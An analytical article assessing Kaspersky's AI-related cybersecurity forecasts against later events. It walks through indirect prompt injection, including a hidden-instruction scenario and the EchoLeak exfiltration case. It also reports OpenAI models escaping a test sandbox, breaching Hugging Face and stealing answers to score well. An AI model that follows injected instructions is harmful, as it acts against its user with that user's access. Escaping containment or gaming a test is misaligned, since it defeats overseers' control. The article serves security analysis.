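# Kaspersky Security Bulletin forecasts on AI and cybersecurity, and how they fared

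## The Bulletin, its AI predictions and how Kaspersky grades them

The Kaspersky Security Bulletin is a yearly series of threat reviews and predictions from the Russian security company Kaspersky. It comes out around the turn of the year as separate reports on fields such as espionage by state-linked hackers, financial crime and threats to consumers. One report, the Story of the Year, covers the theme that Kaspersky thinks marked the year. In December 2023 that theme was artificial intelligence, especially large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text, follow written instructions and produce text or code. The report ended with nine predictions for 2024. Kaspersky has since made new AI forecasts for every year up to 2027, and has publicly graded some of its older predictions. How useful those grades are for judging the forecasts depends on how Kaspersky assigns them.

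### Authors and evidence

Kaspersky's Global Research and Analysis Team (GReAT) makes the predictions on advanced attackers and financial crime. Vladislav Tushkanov, who now heads the company's AI Technology Research Centre, is its usual spokesman for the AI forecasts.

Much of the evidence comes from customers' machines, where Kaspersky's products record what they detect and block. In *Financial sector threat landscape in 2025* (2025), Assolini, Galov and colleagues counted 1,338,357 attacks by banking trojans, programs that steal from bank accounts, in the twelve months to October 2025. GReAT also follows more than 900 advanced persistent threat (APT) groups and operations, according to *Advanced threat predictions for 2025*. An APT is a skilled, usually state-linked group that breaks into chosen targets and stays in their systems. Other staff read criminal forums on the dark web and closed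 channels on Telegram. For *Dark web threats and dark market predictions for 2025*, they counted threads about "drainers", tools that empty cryptocurrency wallets, and found 55 in 2022 and 129 in 2024.

This evidence is weaker for questions about AI, because a detection on a customer's machine records that malicious code tried to run but seldom shows who or what wrote it. Forum posts are more direct evidence. While preparing Kaspersky's *Story of the year* on AI, the company's researchers collected messages in which criminals shared code written with GPT-4 and ways to get round chatbots' restrictions, but they published only examples, not counts. *How AI is driving cybersecurity trends in 2027* (Gibson, 2026) repeats a figure that accompanies the 2027 forecast, of more than 92,000 attacks by May 2026. Those attacks involved malware and unwanted programs disguised as popular AI services, and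 criminals don't need AI to disguise programs this way.

In June 2024 the US government banned sales of Kaspersky software to American customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security argued in *Commerce Department Prohibits Russian Kaspersky Software for U.S. Customers* (2024) that Russia could direct the company and exploit its access to customers' data. Kaspersky also sells protection against the threats it forecasts, so it stands to gain when its forecasts alarm readers.

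### The nine predictions and the later editions

Kaspersky announced the AI report on 11 December 2023. These are its predictions for 2024, in shortened form:

| No. | Prediction for 2024 |
|---|---|
| 1 | New, complex vulnerabilities in products built on LLMs |
| 2 | An AI assistant for cybersecurity specialists |
| 3 | More AI-made visuals in scams |
| 4 | Company-specific LLMs, staff training, stricter workplace policies |
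| 5 | No groundbreaking change in the threat landscape |
| 6 | More initiatives to regulate AI |
| 7 | More fragmented AI regulation |
| 8 | An important role for private companies in making AI rules |
| 9 | Watermarks for AI-generated content |

Kaspersky gave no probabilities for its nine predictions, and its wording ranges from firm to very loose. It wrote that new vulnerabilities "will emerge", but only that there "may be new trends" in company-specific models. It called the security assistant "just a fantasy at this point" but noted in the same entry that products with similar functions already existed, which makes that prediction hard to grade. The fifth prediction is unusual in forecasting that something would *not* happen. Dramatic enough events that year could have refuted it, although Kaspersky did not define "groundbreaking". Kaspersky's announcement, *Cybersecurity in the AI era*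 (2023), has only six headings because it leaves out numbers 4 and 7 and merges number 8 into number 6.

The later editions with something to forecast about AI are these, by date:

- **Late 2024.** The APT predictions for 2025, eight in all, include three on AI: wider use of LLMs by state-linked groups, deepfakes (AI-made images, video or voices that imitate a real person or document) and tampered AI models. Kaspersky's *Crimeware and financial cyberthreats in 2025* adds eleven predictions on financial crime, one of them about AI in defence.
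- **27 November 2024.** On this date Kaspersky (2024) announced its consumer predictions for 2025, among them that AI would become an ordinary part of daily life.
- **13 November 2025.** Assolini and colleagues' finance edition has seven predictions for 2026, including a growing trade in deepfakes and malware that changes its behaviour as it runs.
- **7 January 2026.** Kaspersky (2026) published a set of predictions for 2026 entirely on AI, covering deepfakes, content labels, the use of AI at most stages of an attack and open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run without going through the maker.
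- **5 March 2026.** The APT predictions for 2026 appeared; four of the eight have AI in their headings.
- **November 2026.** Predictions for 2027 on supply chain attacks, which reach a victim through its suppliers' software, were out by 21 November, when they featured in Gadgets Magazine's *Kaspersky Sees AI Models and Agents as 2027's Supply Chain Targets* (2026). Two of the risks that LiveNews.co.nz's *Kaspersky warns of seven supply chain risks for 2027* (2026) lists are altered AI models and backdoors in AI agents, which are LLMs connected to tools so that they can take a series of actions by themselves.
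- **30 November 2026.** Seven AI predictions for 2027 followed, on the date given in CNews' *Горизонт планирования сокращается* (2026), whose title means "The planning horizon is shrinking".

The APT edition is dated 5 March 2026, two months into the year it covers. This matters for judging its forecasts, because they extend only ten months ahead and could draw on what happened in January and February.

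### From prediction to verdict

A prediction unrelated to AI shows how the grading works. Late in 2024, GReAT predicted increasing supply chain attacks on open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and reuse. The team wrote that the number of attacks might not rise but that the number of discoveries "definitely" would. It gave no starting figure and didn't say how large the increase would be. A little over a year later, in *Advanced threat predictions for 2026* (2026), Kucherin, a senior researcher at GReAT, graded it "prediction fulfilled" and cited two cases from 2025: a self-spreading program called Shai-Hulud, which infected more than 500 packages in npm, a public library of JavaScript code, and a hacking tool hidden in another npm package.

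Both attacks happened, and Shai-Hulud was serious. But Kaspersky had forecast a rise, and two cases from one year cannot show a rise without a count for the year before. A checkable forecast would have been something like "a 70% chance that researchers report more malicious npm packages in 2025 than in 2024".

Kaspersky sometimes grades its predictions less than a year after making them. It graded those for 2024 before the year ended, using figures that ran to October or November.

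The results below are a new count of the individual verdicts in the three sets that contain graded AI predictions. Kaspersky labels predictions in the financial-crime set "true", "partially true" or "false".

| Set of predictions | Graded | Fulfilled | Partially | Not fulfilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APT, for 2024 | 9 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Financial crime, for 2024 | 11 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| APT, for 2025 | 8 | 7 | 0 | 1 |
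| Total | 28 | 22 | 2 | 4 |

Five of the 28 predictions concern AI directly. The two for 2024 are that AI-written spear-phishing (deceptive messages tailored to a chosen target) would spread and that AI-powered attacks would increase in financial crime. The other three are for 2025 and belong to the APT set. Kaspersky graded all five as fulfilled except the prediction that APT groups would plant hidden malicious behaviour in popular AI models.

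This count leaves out two other reviews. Kaspersky rated three of its five dark web predictions for 2024 as fulfilled, one as partially fulfilled and one as not fulfilled. None of the five was about AI, and including them would lower the share of fulfilled predictions only from 79% to 76%. Kaspersky also reviewed its consumer forecasts for 2024 in *Consumer and privacy predictions for 2025*, but didn't label each one as fulfilled or not. It conceded, for instance, that a universal tool for checking deepfakes had not appeared.

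Kaspersky sometimes grades its own predictions leniently. One financial-crime prediction was that criminals would exploit three instant-payment systems, Brazil's PIX, India's UPI and FedNow in the United States. Kaspersky marked it true while acknowledging that there had been no major publicly reported fraud tied directly to FedNow. Its grading is stricter elsewhere. GReAT had predicted that more groups would offer hacking for hire, and new ones did emerge among ordinary criminals, but the team recorded a miss because none of them worked at the level of an APT.

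Kaspersky's reasoning can be loose even when it marks its own forecast wrong, which looks more like haste than an attempt to flatter itself. It had expected criminals to move away from zero-day flaws, which attackers exploit before a fix exists, towards flaws already made public. It marked this false, first citing a public catalogue that registered 28,961 vulnerabilities in 2023 and 29,004 in the first eleven months of 2024. Those totals include flaws that nobody exploited, so they have no bearing on which kind criminals used. Kaspersky also cited a more relevant source, on the way widely exploited flaws were first used.

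A bigger gap in the record is that some predictions were never graded. The finance edition of November 2025 reviews the year but doesn't grade the eleven financial-crime predictions for 2025. These included some of the most adventurous forecasts in the series, such as ransomware built to withstand quantum computers. At least one of the eleven might have scored well. Kaspersky had named central banks as a target, and Assolini and colleagues describe thefts through an intermediary with access to reserve accounts at Brazil's central bank.

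No review covering all nine predictions of December 2023 has turned up either, in the Bulletin's later editions or elsewhere, though an outside review is harder to rule out. Kaspersky's *Story of the Year* (2024) is about global IT outages and mentions the previous year's AI theme in one sentence. A reader's comment under the original report was, in effect, that 2024 and 2025 had passed and 2026 had brought nothing very new.

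Kaspersky makes stronger claims about its predictions in its marketing. *What awaits us in 2025?* calls them "often spot-on" and names two successes: a rise in scams around games that pay their players and the spread of voice deepfakes. Both come from the consumer predictions for 2024, several others of which came only partly true.

### What the tallies leave out

Forecasters who state probabilities can score themselves with the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the mean squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

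Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here *p* is the probability the forecaster gave to an event, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and N is the number of forecasts. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25, because *p* and *o* always differ by 0.5.

Suppose that Kaspersky had put 80% on each of its five AI predictions, and take its own verdicts as correct. For each of the four that came true the gap is 0.2, and its square 0.04. For the one that failed the gap is 0.8, and its square 0.64. The sum is 0.80, and dividing by five gives 0.16, which is better than the 0.25 of the coin-flipper. Other forecasters could have made the same five predictions with different degrees of confidence:

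| Imaginary forecaster | Probability on the four hits | Probability on the miss | Tally | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately confident throughout | 80% | 80% | 4 of 5 | 0.16 |
| Nearly certain throughout | 99% | 99% | 4 of 5 | 0.20 |
| Surer of the hits than of the miss | 95% | 60% | 4 of 5 | 0.07 |

All three have the same tally. The last knew more than the others, since its doubt was about the right prediction, but a list of verdicts doesn't show this. Kaspersky published no probabilities, so it has no Brier score, and its wording is a poor substitute. It wrote that "we will most likely see" attacks involving tampered AI models, which was the only one of the five predictions that failed.

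Five predictions are also very few. If a stricter grader had turned one of the four hits into a miss, the forecaster who said 80% throughout would have scored 0.28, worse than the coin-flipper. This sensitivity is a concern because some verdicts, including the one on deepfakes, rest on a single case.

A good score would not be enough to show forecasting skill either, because it is easy to earn on safe questions. Anyone who puts 99% on five near-certain events will get a nearly perfect score, close to zero, without telling readers anything new. It is more useful to compare the score with that of a simple rule applied to the same questions, such as predicting that whatever grew last year will grow again. Several of the 28 predictions would probably do no better than that rule. All three sets forecast more activity by hacktivists, people who hack for a political cause, and Kaspersky graded all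 three forecasts as correct. They count as three correct predictions, although they test much the same expectation.

Tushkanov has in effect defended vague predictions, saying in remarks that Gibson quotes that AI is moving so fast that exact predictions even a year ahead have become "nearly impossible". He may be right, but a forecaster can express uncertainty by giving a well-defined event a probability, such as 60%. Readers can then check a year later whether the event happened.

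## Forecasts about attackers using AI

The boldest of Kaspersky's nine predictions for 2024 was that generative AI would make "no groundbreaking difference" to the threat landscape. Kaspersky noted in the same report that governments were more worried: a US executive order and G7 principles treated AI-assisted cyberattacks as a danger on a par with chatbots that help people make chemical or biological weapons. Kaspersky also doubted that threats would change significantly "any time soon" after 2024. The forecast for 2024 came true, but the broader claim held for less than two years.

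### Why Kaspersky expected little change

Kaspersky gave three reasons. AI tools often did not help criminals much, because they were not good enough or were too hard to use. Where AI could automate attacks, it could equally automate red teaming, in which specialists test an organisation's security by attacking it with permission. And if AI helped criminals write malware faster, defenders would write their code faster too.

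Kaspersky based its judgement about quality on its own experience with LLMs, which invented answers once a task went beyond the basics. A search engine found most of the same hacking advice more efficiently. Kaspersky also expected AI-written phishing to have little effect, because the skilled criminals behind the largest email frauds don't need help writing, and filters usually block bulk spam by its metadata, regardless of its text.

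This was a fair description of the tools of 2023, but it soon became outdated for deepfakes. Kaspersky thought that a believable fake voice or video took skill and effort that ordinary criminals lacked. In 2024 fraudsters used a fake video to trick an employee of a Hong Kong company into transferring about $25.5 million, as Kaspersky reported late that year. *Crimeware and financial cyberthreats in 2025* gives two Brazilian examples that are stronger evidence against Kaspersky's view. A seller known as Gringo 171 offered tools for defeating biometric checks to any criminal who wanted them, so criminals who lacked the skill could buy it. Police also arrested a group that had opened thousands of bank accounts with fake faces.

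Kaspersky was right that the same software can serve attackers and testers, but this didn't favour defenders as the company had hoped. In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned that attackers were using agent software "originally designed for red teaming" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

The argument that attackers and defenders gain equally from faster coding is stronger for organisations that write software than for those that only run it. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Every organisation that uses the software must then install the fixes before attackers exploit the flaws. The NCSC's *One does not simply defend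 agentically* states that defenders "can't use AI in the same way attackers can". This is probably largely because an attacker loses little when an AI agent breaks something on a stranger's network, while a defender's agent may take down its owner's systems. David Chismon, a chief technology officer at the NCSC, expects AI to help attackers more than defenders, at least in the short term.

In the same season, *Crimeware and financial cyberthreats in 2024*, by another Kaspersky team, seemed to contradict the sceptical forecast by predicting an "upsurge" of AI-powered attacks on the financial industry. The forecasts can both be true, because attacks can become more numerous without changing in kind, and the financial-crime team expected many of the new campaigns to be of lower quality. Their reasoning is harder to reconcile, because the sceptical forecast treated AI as too weak or too awkward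 to help criminals much, while the financial-crime team expected it to make it easier for new criminals to start. The Brazilian examples favour the financial-crime team's view.

### Rival forecasts for 2024

*Critical Scalability*, the forecast for 2024 from the Japanese security company Trend Micro, was more specific about fraud. It expected generative AI to improve the lures in targeted scams and singled out voice cloning as the technique that criminals would abuse more. Trend Micro thought cloning would remain a targeted threat because an attacker needed many recordings of the victim's voice. The Hong Kong fraud was targeted, although it used a fake video. By late 2024, however, Kaspersky was describing services that needed only a few voice samples.

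The most carefully constructed of these forecasts was the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, published on 24 January 2024, six weeks after Kaspersky's. It used a British government yardstick that ties each probability term to a range. "Almost certain" means about 95% or more, "highly likely" 80–90% and "unlikely" 25–35%. The NCSC judged that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of attacks over two years, mainly by improving existing techniques, and that more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. It also estimated how much AI would help each type of attacker at each stage of an attack, on a scale where plain "uplift" ranks between "moderate" and "significant".

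| Stage of an attack | Highly capable states | Other capable states, organised crime | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researching the target | Moderate uplift | Moderate uplift | Uplift |
| Deceiving people, stealing passwords | Uplift | Uplift | Significant uplift |
| Building malware and exploits | Realistic possibility of uplift | Minimal uplift | Moderate uplift |
| Moving from machine to machine inside a network | Minimal uplift | Minimal uplift | No uplift |
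| Copying data out | Uplift | Uplift | Uplift |

The NCSC thus forecast more attacks of familiar kinds, combining two predictions that Kaspersky had made in separate reports. It also stated an assumption on which the forecast depended, that no significant breakthrough towards transformative AI would come within the two years.

Talos, the threat research group of the network equipment maker Cisco, later reached much the same view of 2024. It wrote that AI had not rewritten "the cybercrime playbook", though criminals had used it to scale up deception, polish phishing messages and automate research on their targets. Cisco sells security products and has no commercial reason to play down a threat, which makes its assessment more persuasive. Kaspersky's sceptical prediction should therefore count as correct for 2024.

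### From assistant to operator

The first clear change came in November 2025, when Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The company had found spies misusing its coding agent and stopped them. It attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and that the agent did 80–90% of the work, from studying targets to preparing stolen data for removal. People intervened at only four to six decision points per intrusion, according to ISACA's *AI Driven Ransomware Fuels Rise in New Cyberthreat Groups*.

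The percentage is Anthropic's own estimate, and it depends on how one counts work, since a few human decisions may matter more than thousands of automated steps. Even so, an agent that does most of an intrusion is hard to reconcile with the NCSC's forecast that AI would give states "minimal uplift" in moving around inside a network. Anthropic published its account two months before the NCSC's two-year forecast period ended.

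Trend Micro's view had also hardened. In its forecast for 2026, *The AI-fication of Cyberthreats*, the company wrote that AI had "industrialized" cyberthreats and that criminals now needed to know how to use AI tools rather than have deep technical expertise.

On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks, affecting organisations in several sectors. It attributed the attacks' low cost largely to the wide availability of agent frameworks, which attackers combined with cheap open models or with access bought from illegal resellers. Attackers reportedly used one framework, Artex, to breach the European Commission in October, and the FBI had warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups were using it. But the NCSC stressed, in the post that Martin covered, that the weaknesses were not new and that good security practice would prevent nearly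 everything it had seen.

Three weeks earlier, officials had said that a surge in newly discovered vulnerabilities had not yet led to a matching rise in exploitation. Both statements can be true if the agents mostly exploit old weaknesses, such as forgotten keys and unprotected interfaces, as the NCSC says they do.

Kaspersky never defined "groundbreaking difference". If the phrase means new kinds of attack, a defender of the 2023 forecast could still cite the NCSC's warning. If it includes changes in cost, speed and the number of people able to attack, AI had plainly made such a difference by late 2026.

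Laboratory tests confirm that the underlying ability grew fast. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated company networks and measures whether models can break into them unaided. In April 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulation of a small, weakly defended network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that two OpenAI models had solved the institute's hardest network, which had stronger controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

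The conditions favoured the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains that AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The lack of a security team matters especially because the NCSC finds that today's attack agents are noisy and easy to detect. Twelve runs is also a small sample, since a model with a true success rate of 78% would still succeed in all twelve about 5% of the time. But the quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50, so an attacker could afford many failures.

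The British NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, called fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" and predicted that skilled people would stay involved. The espionage campaign was consistent with that forecast, since people still made the key decisions. The AISI tests challenge it because the AI worked without people, though only in a simulation. Gibson also mentions a 2026 accident in which an OpenAI agent found a way onto the internet and hacked into several organisations without anyone ordering an attack. If "unlikely" means 30%, the NCSC's Brier score on this question will be 0.09 if no such attack occurs and 0.49 if one does.

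### The evidence for AI phishing and deepfakes

Kaspersky rated its forecasts about AI phishing and deepfakes favourably. It was probably right about the general direction, but several of the cases it relied on are a poor match for the forecasts.

Kaspersky's report described only one case in detail to support its forecast of AI-assisted spear-phishing in 2024. A hacker, allegedly from the North Korean group Lazarus, applied for a job at the security company KnowBe4 using a stock photograph altered by AI. The applicant was hired and gained access to the internal network before KnowBe4's security team noticed further hacking attempts. The AI element in this case was the photograph, whereas the forecast concerned phishing. The report later gave better evidence, noting that OpenAI had closed accounts linked to state-affiliated groups that were using its models for spear-phishing, translation,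 scripting and research.

In its financial-crime verdict for the same year, Kaspersky says that about 21% of phishing emails "are now generated by AI", but gives no source or counting method. The method matters because software for detecting AI-written text misses some of it and flags some human writing, and a sample of emails that filters caught may differ from those that got through. Kaspersky also gives no comparable figure for 2023. Even if the 21% is accurate, it doesn't mean that phishing grew by 21%, because criminals who used to write their own messages may have switched to AI. AI-written emails may also be no more likely to get through, since Kaspersky argued in 2023 that filters stop most spam regardless of its wording.

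Kaspersky's heading for one of its 2025 forecasts was simply that APT groups would use deepfakes. In the text, Kaspersky expected the groups to adopt voice cloning and to impersonate key people in convincing messages or videos. Kucherin marked the forecast fulfilled because of a campaign against South Korean targets, in which attackers added AI-made military identity cards to spear-phishing messages. A forged card is a deepfake in the broad sense, so the heading came true. But Kaspersky's stated concern was that people instinctively trust a familiar voice, and a card doesn't exploit that trust, so "partially fulfilled" would have been a fairer grade.

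To support the verdict on wider use of LLMs by state-linked groups, Kucherin cited two operations by the group BlueNoroff, which had used AI to help develop its malware. Kaspersky's review doesn't mention Anthropic's account of a far more automated campaign, published four months earlier, which would have been stronger evidence.

### The forecasts for 2026

In January 2026 Kaspersky predicted that attackers would use AI across most stages of an attack. Anthropic had already documented one group doing this, so the only open question was whether the practice would spread. The NCSC's warning and the FBI's alert show that it did, as both describe criminals as well as states using agents. This is the clearest success among the forecasts for 2026. Kaspersky also predicted that attackers would try to hide signs of AI involvement, but the noisy frameworks of the autumn suggest that many made little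 effort to do so.

It also expected open-weight models to approach the best closed ones in many cybersecurity tasks, which was partly borne out at best. Open-weight models were evidently good enough for real attacks, since the NCSC names "cheap, capable open models" among the causes of the rise, but attacking neglected systems takes less capability than matching the best closed models. AISI's December results cover only OpenAI's models, which improved so much during the year that an open-weight model could have got much better and still fallen further behind.

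Kucherin predicted in March that AI would make it harder to work out who was behind an attack. Analysts have long relied on coding habits and on the errors typical of speakers of a particular native language, and AI produces neutral, standard text and code without them. The argument is plausible and fits the events of 2026 in one respect, because a framework used by both criminals and state groups reveals little about who is using it. A better test would be to count how often investigators fail to name a culprit. Heavy use of AI does not always hide an attacker. Anthropic could name a state sponsor with high confidence, presumably in part because the group had used Anthropic's own service.

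Kucherin's forecast that attackers would increasingly use AI to develop malware in full is even harder to check. Neither of his two examples shows malware written entirely by AI. The FunkSec group relied heavily on AI assistance, and in the RevengeHotels campaign LLMs wrote a significant part of the code that first infects a machine and downloads the rest of the malware. ISACA reports that attackers have begun to deploy "AI-enabled malware directly in live operations", but a program that uses AI while it runs is different from one that AI wrote. Investigators can often observe a program using AI, but to establish that AI wrote it, they usually need the attacker's working files or chat records, so the forecast could come true without anyone being able to prove it.

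The last of these forecasts was that real-time face and voice swapping would remain a tool for advanced users. Kaspersky expected the risk in targeted attacks to grow, but thought wide adoption unlikely because the technology was still difficult to set up. The same reasoning had failed for other deepfakes in 2024, when sellers offered ready-made tools that spared customers the difficult setup. A fair test would therefore consider what unskilled criminals can buy or rent as well as what they can set up themselves.

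### Two forecasts for 2027

For 2027, Kaspersky expects attacks through AI agents to become commonplace, with people setting objectives and supervising while the model does the work. That describes the 2025 espionage campaign quite well, and Kaspersky published the forecast six days after the NCSC reported a marked rise. The forecast is likely to come true, so it is not very informative. As Gibson reports it, it leaves open how common such attacks will be and how many will succeed.

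Kaspersky takes more of a risk in predicting that AI-enabled attacks "will no longer depend on providers". Attackers can already use open models for offensive work, remove their safeguards and often run them on consumer hardware. Kaspersky concludes that AI companies' controls on their own services will have little effect on attackers.

The first part of this is well supported, but the conclusion goes too far. In the autumn of 2026, some attackers were paying illegal resellers for access to models on providers' services, which suggests that those models still offered something they wanted. CNews reported that Kaspersky's own researchers saw growing demand on the dark web that year for models without built-in restrictions, so safeguards evidently still hindered some criminals. The two models that solved AISI's hardest network had their safeguards disabled. As long as the strongest models are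 closed, provider controls can keep the most capable tools from some attackers, even if they can't prevent simpler attacks.

If attackers moved entirely to local models, investigators would also lose a source of evidence. Anthropic detected the 2025 campaign because the spies were using its model. When attackers run a model on their own computers, no provider sees their instructions, and outsiders have to infer AI's role from traces on victims' networks.

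## Forecasts about flaws in AI assistants and AI tools for defenders

In its first prediction for 2024, Kaspersky treated AI as a target, expecting "new complex vulnerabilities" where probabilistic AI meets deterministic software as companies built LLMs into consumer products. Deterministic software does the same thing whenever it gets the same input, so a developer who has tested a calendar program knows roughly how it will behave. An LLM may respond differently to the same input each time. When a model's output can trigger actions in the calendar program, the combined system can do whatever the program can, but its behavior is as hard to predict as the model's. Researchers have since found flaws of this kind, although the worst incidents of 2026 also depended on older weaknesses such as stolen credentials.

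### How a document can hijack an assistant

The best-known of these flaws is prompt injection, in which text makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. It works because the operator's instructions, the user's question and any document the model looks up all reach it as ordinary text. The model is supposed to prioritize the operator's instructions, but carefully written text can override them. Kaspersky noted in 2023 that such weaknesses may be inherent to LLMs, which would make them harder to fix than bugs. In indirect injection, the attacker puts the text in a document or web page that the model reads, and so needs no access to the assistant.

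Suppose an office worker has an assistant that can read and send mail and change the calendar, and asks it to summarise a supplier's proposal. An attacker has added a paragraph to the file in white text on a white background, so the worker can't see it, but the assistant receives it with the rest of the text. The paragraph contains instructions to do something else as well and to leave this out of the summary. If the assistant complies, it acts with the worker's access rights, so the mail server handles the request like any other.

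A low success rate may be enough. If a hidden instruction works in 1% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, an attacker who sends 300 documents containing it has a 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

As an example of the rules that developers would need, Kaspersky proposed that software should never carry out a "potentially destructive action" at an LLM's request without the user's approval. Whether this protects the office worker depends on what the hidden paragraph asks for:

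| Hidden request | Does the approval rule stop it? |
|---|---|
| Delete next week's appointments | Yes, if the worker reads the approval message |
| Forward a confidential contract to an outsider | Only if the developer counts sending mail as destructive |
| Swap the supplier's bank details in the summary for the attacker's | No, because a summary needs no approval |
| Put private data into the web address of an image in the answer | No, because the program loads the image automatically and sends the data out with the request |

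Even in the first case, ordinary software has to write the approval message and show the real action, since a hijacked model could misdescribe it. People who approve dozens of harmless requests a day also tend to stop reading them.

Kaspersky has since widened its advice. In its November 2026 recommendations, carried by LiveNews.co.nz, it tells companies to run agents in an isolated environment and give them only the access they need. Limiting access helps where approval doesn't, because it can keep an assistant from opening the contracts and leaking them.

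### EchoLeak and the Binance theft

The last row of the table resembles a real case. In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published a flaw called EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's emails, files and chats. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked Copilot about a related subject, it could retrieve that email together with internal documents, follow the instructions and put confidential data in the address of an image. The employee's program then requested the image, sending the data out of the company without a click from the employee.

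The researchers bypassed Microsoft's filter for injected instructions and its restrictions on outside links. Their attack needed a model that followed instructions in a stranger's text and web software that fetched an image as designed, which closely fits Kaspersky's description of the coming flaws. The approval rule would not have helped, because the employee had no action to approve. Microsoft fixed the flaw before publication and said that it had affected no customers, so EchoLeak is evidence that a vulnerability existed but not that it caused damage.

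The prediction came true on time. In August 2024, the security researcher Johann Rehberger published an attack similar to EchoLeak on the same assistant, although the victim had to click a link. EchoLeak itself came too late to count. The prediction was fairly safe, since Kaspersky's own report already described indirect injection through tools that send email or change appointments.

The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 did far more harm but matches the prediction less closely. Muncaster (2026), in *Fake Interview of Software Engineer Led to Binance Mega-Heist*, summarises the exchange's account. In September the attackers, whom the FBI linked to North Korea, put a software engineer through two sham job interviews and had the engineer download an "assignment" containing malicious code onto a work computer. On 20 October they used that computer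 to reach an internal AI tool, and used the tool to compromise two colleagues' machines. One of those machines held a token for deploying software. Nine days later the attackers used stolen credentials to launch a malicious script, and the thefts took about four minutes.

Nothing in that account suggests prompt injection. The attackers reached the tool from a legitimate employee's computer, so a request for that employee's approval would probably have gone to the attackers. Requiring approval from the two colleagues, on separate devices, might have stopped them. Binance has since rebuilt the tool and its access controls, which suggests that the tool had let anyone who reached it do too much.

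The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post (*Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*) that the AI tool was the only new element in the theft. That seems right, since attackers have long used shared administrative systems to move from one employee's machine to another, and here they used an AI tool in the same way.

### What the tenfold rise counts

Kaspersky (2026) announced in August that vulnerabilities in AI services had "surged tenfold" in the first half of the year. Its vulnerability database held 935 flaws in AI and LLM services, including tools and plugins, for the second quarter of 2026, ten times as many as for the last quarter of 2025. The count covers published flaws and doesn't measure how many of them attackers used or how many companies ran the affected software.

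Published flaws can increase because there are more AI products, because the products are worse or because more people are searching, and by 2026 many of the searchers had AI to help them. Kaspersky reported 119 critical flaws in the second quarter, almost five times the number at the end of 2025. That implies about 25 of the 94 flaws in the earlier quarter were critical. The critical share therefore fell from roughly a quarter to an eighth, which suggests that the typical flaw found became less serious.

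The most common problems were weak access control, faulty authentication and authorisation, and injection. The first two long predate AI assistants. "Injection" in such lists usually includes older attacks on databases and command lines, so it can't be treated as a count of prompt injections. The tenfold rise confirms that AI products brought many more vulnerabilities, but it is little evidence of whether they were new and complex, as Kaspersky had predicted.

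### An agent that needed no attacker

In EchoLeak and the Binance theft, somebody set out to misuse an AI system. In July 2026, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a different kind of incident, in which an AI agent had broken into its systems. OpenAI (2026) established that its own models were responsible. It had been testing the models' hacking skills on a set of exercises called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards against cyber misuse reduced.

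The test environment had no direct internet access. It allowed the models only to install software packages through an internal server. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that server, moved through OpenAI's research network and reached a machine with internet access. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the exercises, broke into its systems and took the answers from its production database.

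No outsider had planted an instruction, and nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but the test did tell them to pursue advanced hacking. Cameron (2026), in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack*, wrote that the agent "ran amok". In OpenAI's narrower account, the models pursued a test score by means that nobody had authorised.

Gibson reports that Kaspersky, in its summary of the incident, described the agent as hacking into the infrastructure of "several organisations". OpenAI's updates to the end of July describe one such break-in, at Hugging Face. In the same incident, the models also used exposed credentials to enter one account on each of four other services, a much smaller intrusion.

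An approval rule could have prevented this if ordinary software had enforced it on every outgoing connection. But a test of what models can do alone allows few approvals, and OpenAI relied on isolation, which failed because of a flaw in a conventional product. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that agents escaped a secured environment again in September, despite the improvements OpenAI had made after the first incident.

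Kaspersky's forecasts largely overlook this kind of harm. The 2023 approval rule would apply, because it covers any destructive request from a model, whatever the cause. But the predictions are about attackers who use AI, attackers who target AI and people who use AI badly. Kaspersky cites the OpenAI incident as background to its 2027 forecast, yet its seven AI predictions for that year don't include more such accidents caused by agents. OpenAI expects intrusions by AI agents to become more common, even though it has less reason than Kaspersky to publicize the problem.

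### Backdoored models, a miss that came back

Kaspersky's clearest miss in the series was its forecast that in 2025 APT groups would target popular open-source models and datasets, introducing "malicious code or biases" that would be hard to detect and would spread widely. Many companies download and adapt such models, so one altered copy could reach many victims.

Kucherin graded this forecast "not fulfilled" in March 2026. GReAT had seen no confirmed case in which investigators found a deliberately backdoored, widely distributed large model in an APT campaign. Kucherin added that attackers were already targeting the software around AI models.

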